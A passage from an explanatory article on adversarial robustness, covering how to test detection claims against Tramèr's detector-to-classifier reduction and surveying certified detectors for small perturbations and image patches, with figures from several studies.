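Although the implied classifier may take longer than the age of the universe to run, its existence would probably still be a breakthrough. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether unlimited computation would make robust classification easier, but gives reasons to doubt it. Building the classifier takes no more training data than the original detector, and lack of data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but doesn't generalize well to new images, and more computation hasn't solved that. A detection claim that implies a classifier far more robust than any known one is therefore suspicious, though not proven false.

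#### A claim that passes

Adaptive PGD with a limit of 8/255 bypassed Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier 57.2% of the time on CIFAR-10. Subtracting that rate, the 5.6% false alarms and the 7.0% classifier error from 100% leaves a robust share of about 30%. This is well below the 79% that Tramèr's comparison classifier reached at 4/255, so the claim is plausible.

Passing this check doesn't confirm the 30%, though, because each attack aimed at one chosen wrong class. An attacker who could try all nine wrong classes would probably do better.

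The comparison should use the best current classifier, since Tramèr's figures date from about 2021. A large excess over that classifier's robustness would still be remarkable, because Zhang and colleagues, who fooled commercial image services in 2026, describe visual robustness as largely unsolved.

### Screens and attackers outside the theorem

The proof assumes that an attacker can reach every input within $\varepsilon$ of the original, which isn't true of real network traffic. Suppose a bot's check-in needs 800 bytes, and the bot can add padding but can't send less. It pads the flow to 865 bytes, and the screen rejects it. A search within 100 bytes might find a harmless 770-byte flow that the system accepts and labels benign. That label is correct for the harmless flow but wrong for the bot's. Because the bot can't send the 770-byte flow, a screen can be robust against everything the bot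 can do and still not yield a robust classifier. The check therefore can't show that a detection claim is implausible when the attacker is limited in this way.

The theorem also doesn't cover screens that use query history, because it requires the system to judge each input independently of earlier queries. A history-based screen may accept an image the first time and reject a nearly identical one after 50 similar queries. It would probably also flag the search in the construction, which submits many slightly different versions of one input.

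The third exception is the adversarial patch, a small region of an image where the attacker can change every pixel freely. If one patch turns the original into the altered image and the search then changes a second patch in the opposite corner, no single small patch covers both changes. The step in the proof that adds the two distances therefore fails.

### Detectors with guarantees for small changes

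Certified detectors come with a proof that no permitted attack on certain inputs can succeed, so this guarantee doesn't depend on how strong the test attacks were. Researchers usually prove this by calculating limits on what a model can output after any permitted change.

The small IDS from earlier calls a flow malicious if $z=2x_1-x_2-0.5$ is above zero. For the malicious flow $(1.0,\,0.5)$, changing each feature by up to 0.1 keeps $x_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest possible $z$ is then $1.8-0.6-0.5=0.7$, so no such change can make the IDS call the flow benign. This guarantee does not hold for changes of up to 0.4, as the earlier attack showed.

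Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation through every layer of a network. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, note that it takes only two forward passes. But the intervals grow too wide in deeper networks, so the method fails to certify some inputs that are safe. A more precise method splits the problem into cases by whether each uncertain neuron is on or off. With $N$ uncertain neurons, it may have to examine $2^N$ cases.

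The designer adds detection by giving the classifier an extra "abstain" class. The guarantee then requires that, after any permitted change to the input, either the true class or the abstain class scores higher than every wrong class. Tramèr compares one such detector, by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, with a certified classifier for CIFAR-10.

| Certified classifier | Certified detector |
|---|---|
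| 39% at 4/255 | 37% at 8/255 |
| 33% at 8/255 | 32% at 16/255 |

The detector protects nearly as many images as the classifier does, against changes twice as large, as we would expect from the theorem. These rates are low, and even the better detector result leaves 63% of images without a guarantee.

Baharlouei and colleagues use several abstain classes because one may not capture every kind of altered image. Adding classes alone doesn't work, since training tends to send all the adversarial examples to a few of the classes, so they added a term to the training objective that spreads the examples out. They report a gain of more than 5% in verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 over a single abstain class.

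#### Guarantees for one kind of error

A certified classifier can also serve as a screen that rejects any input it can't certify. This is a practical version of the reverse construction that replaces the search with a quick calculation. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) shows how to calculate a region that contains every output a permitted change could produce. If the predicted class is the same throughout that region, the input can't be adversarial. The screen flags every adversarial example within the size limit, but it also flags some clean inputs.

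*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) offers the same guarantee for $L_2$ changes to inputs of existing classifiers, again with some false alarms. It contrasts this with an earlier method by Shumailov and colleagues, which guarantees that every flagged input is adversarial but misses some attacks. Shumailov's guarantee would suit a network where reviewers would otherwise face thousands of false alarms a day. Guaranteed detection suits a system where one missed attack could be disastrous and rejecting clean inputs does little harm.

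### Guarantees against image patches

Certified rates are much higher for patches, because a defender can cover the part of the image that the attacker changed. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the screen uses a set of masks large enough that at least one hides any possible patch completely. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the whole image.
2. Run it again on a copy for each mask, with the masked area blanked out.
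3. Reject the image if any copy gets a different label from the whole image.

Suppose the classifier labels every masked copy of a clean image correctly. If an attacker adds a patch, one of the masks hides it completely. With that mask applied, the patched image is identical to the clean one, so it still gets the correct label. If the patch has given the whole image a wrong label, that label differs from the masked copy's, and the screen rejects the image. The proof holds even if the attacker knows every mask.

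*PatchGuard++* (2021) masks the network's internal features instead of pixels, which requires less computation. Against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, its provable accuracy was 92.2% on ImageNette, which has only 10 classes. Rates are lower on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 36 masks and a classifier with 82.5% accuracy on clean images. The three-step rule certified 69.3% of the images.

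The remaining images are at real risk. Zhou and colleagues ran a patch attack and found that more than a quarter of ImageNet images had a patched version that got past the rule.

HiCert also rejects an image when the classifier labels any masked copy with a confidence below a threshold. This extends the guarantee to clean images for which some masked copies get a wrong label, provided the confidence in those wrong labels is below the threshold. If the patch sits under one of those masks, the attack doesn't change that masked copy, so its confidence stays low and HiCert rejects the image.

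| Method | Images classified correctly and certified | False alarms on correctly classified clean images | Correct, certified and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step rule | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |

HiCert certifies almost every image that the classifier gets right, but rejects nearly half of those images when they are clean. Zhou and colleagues count an image as certified even if the screen always rejects it, so with a threshold of 1 HiCert would certify every image by rejecting them all. Tramèr's definition counts a rejected clean image as a failure, so the figures comparable to his robust share are in the last column, where the simpler rule does much better.

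Definitions also differ on what the screen must detect. *CrossCert* (2024) requires an alarm only when a patch changes the classifier's label. If the classifier already mistakes a cliff warning for another sign, an attacker could add a patch that keeps the wrong label but prevents the alarm that the clean image would have raised. Zhou and colleagues require an alarm for any patched image with a wrong label, which prevents this attack on the images they certify.

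HiCert took 0.16 seconds per image in its main setting, and larger masks reduced this to as little as 0.02 seconds by requiring fewer copies. False alarms are a bigger problem for most uses. Even the three-step rule, at 16%, would reject 160,000 of every million correctly classified clean images. Zhou and colleagues suggest photographing an object several times before deciding, which is practical at a checkpoint but not for a single uploaded image.

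For flow records, the exhaustive search described earlier can give a similar guarantee without masks or intervals. If every version of a malicious flow that the attacker can produce triggers either the IDS or the screen, that flow is certified against that attacker.
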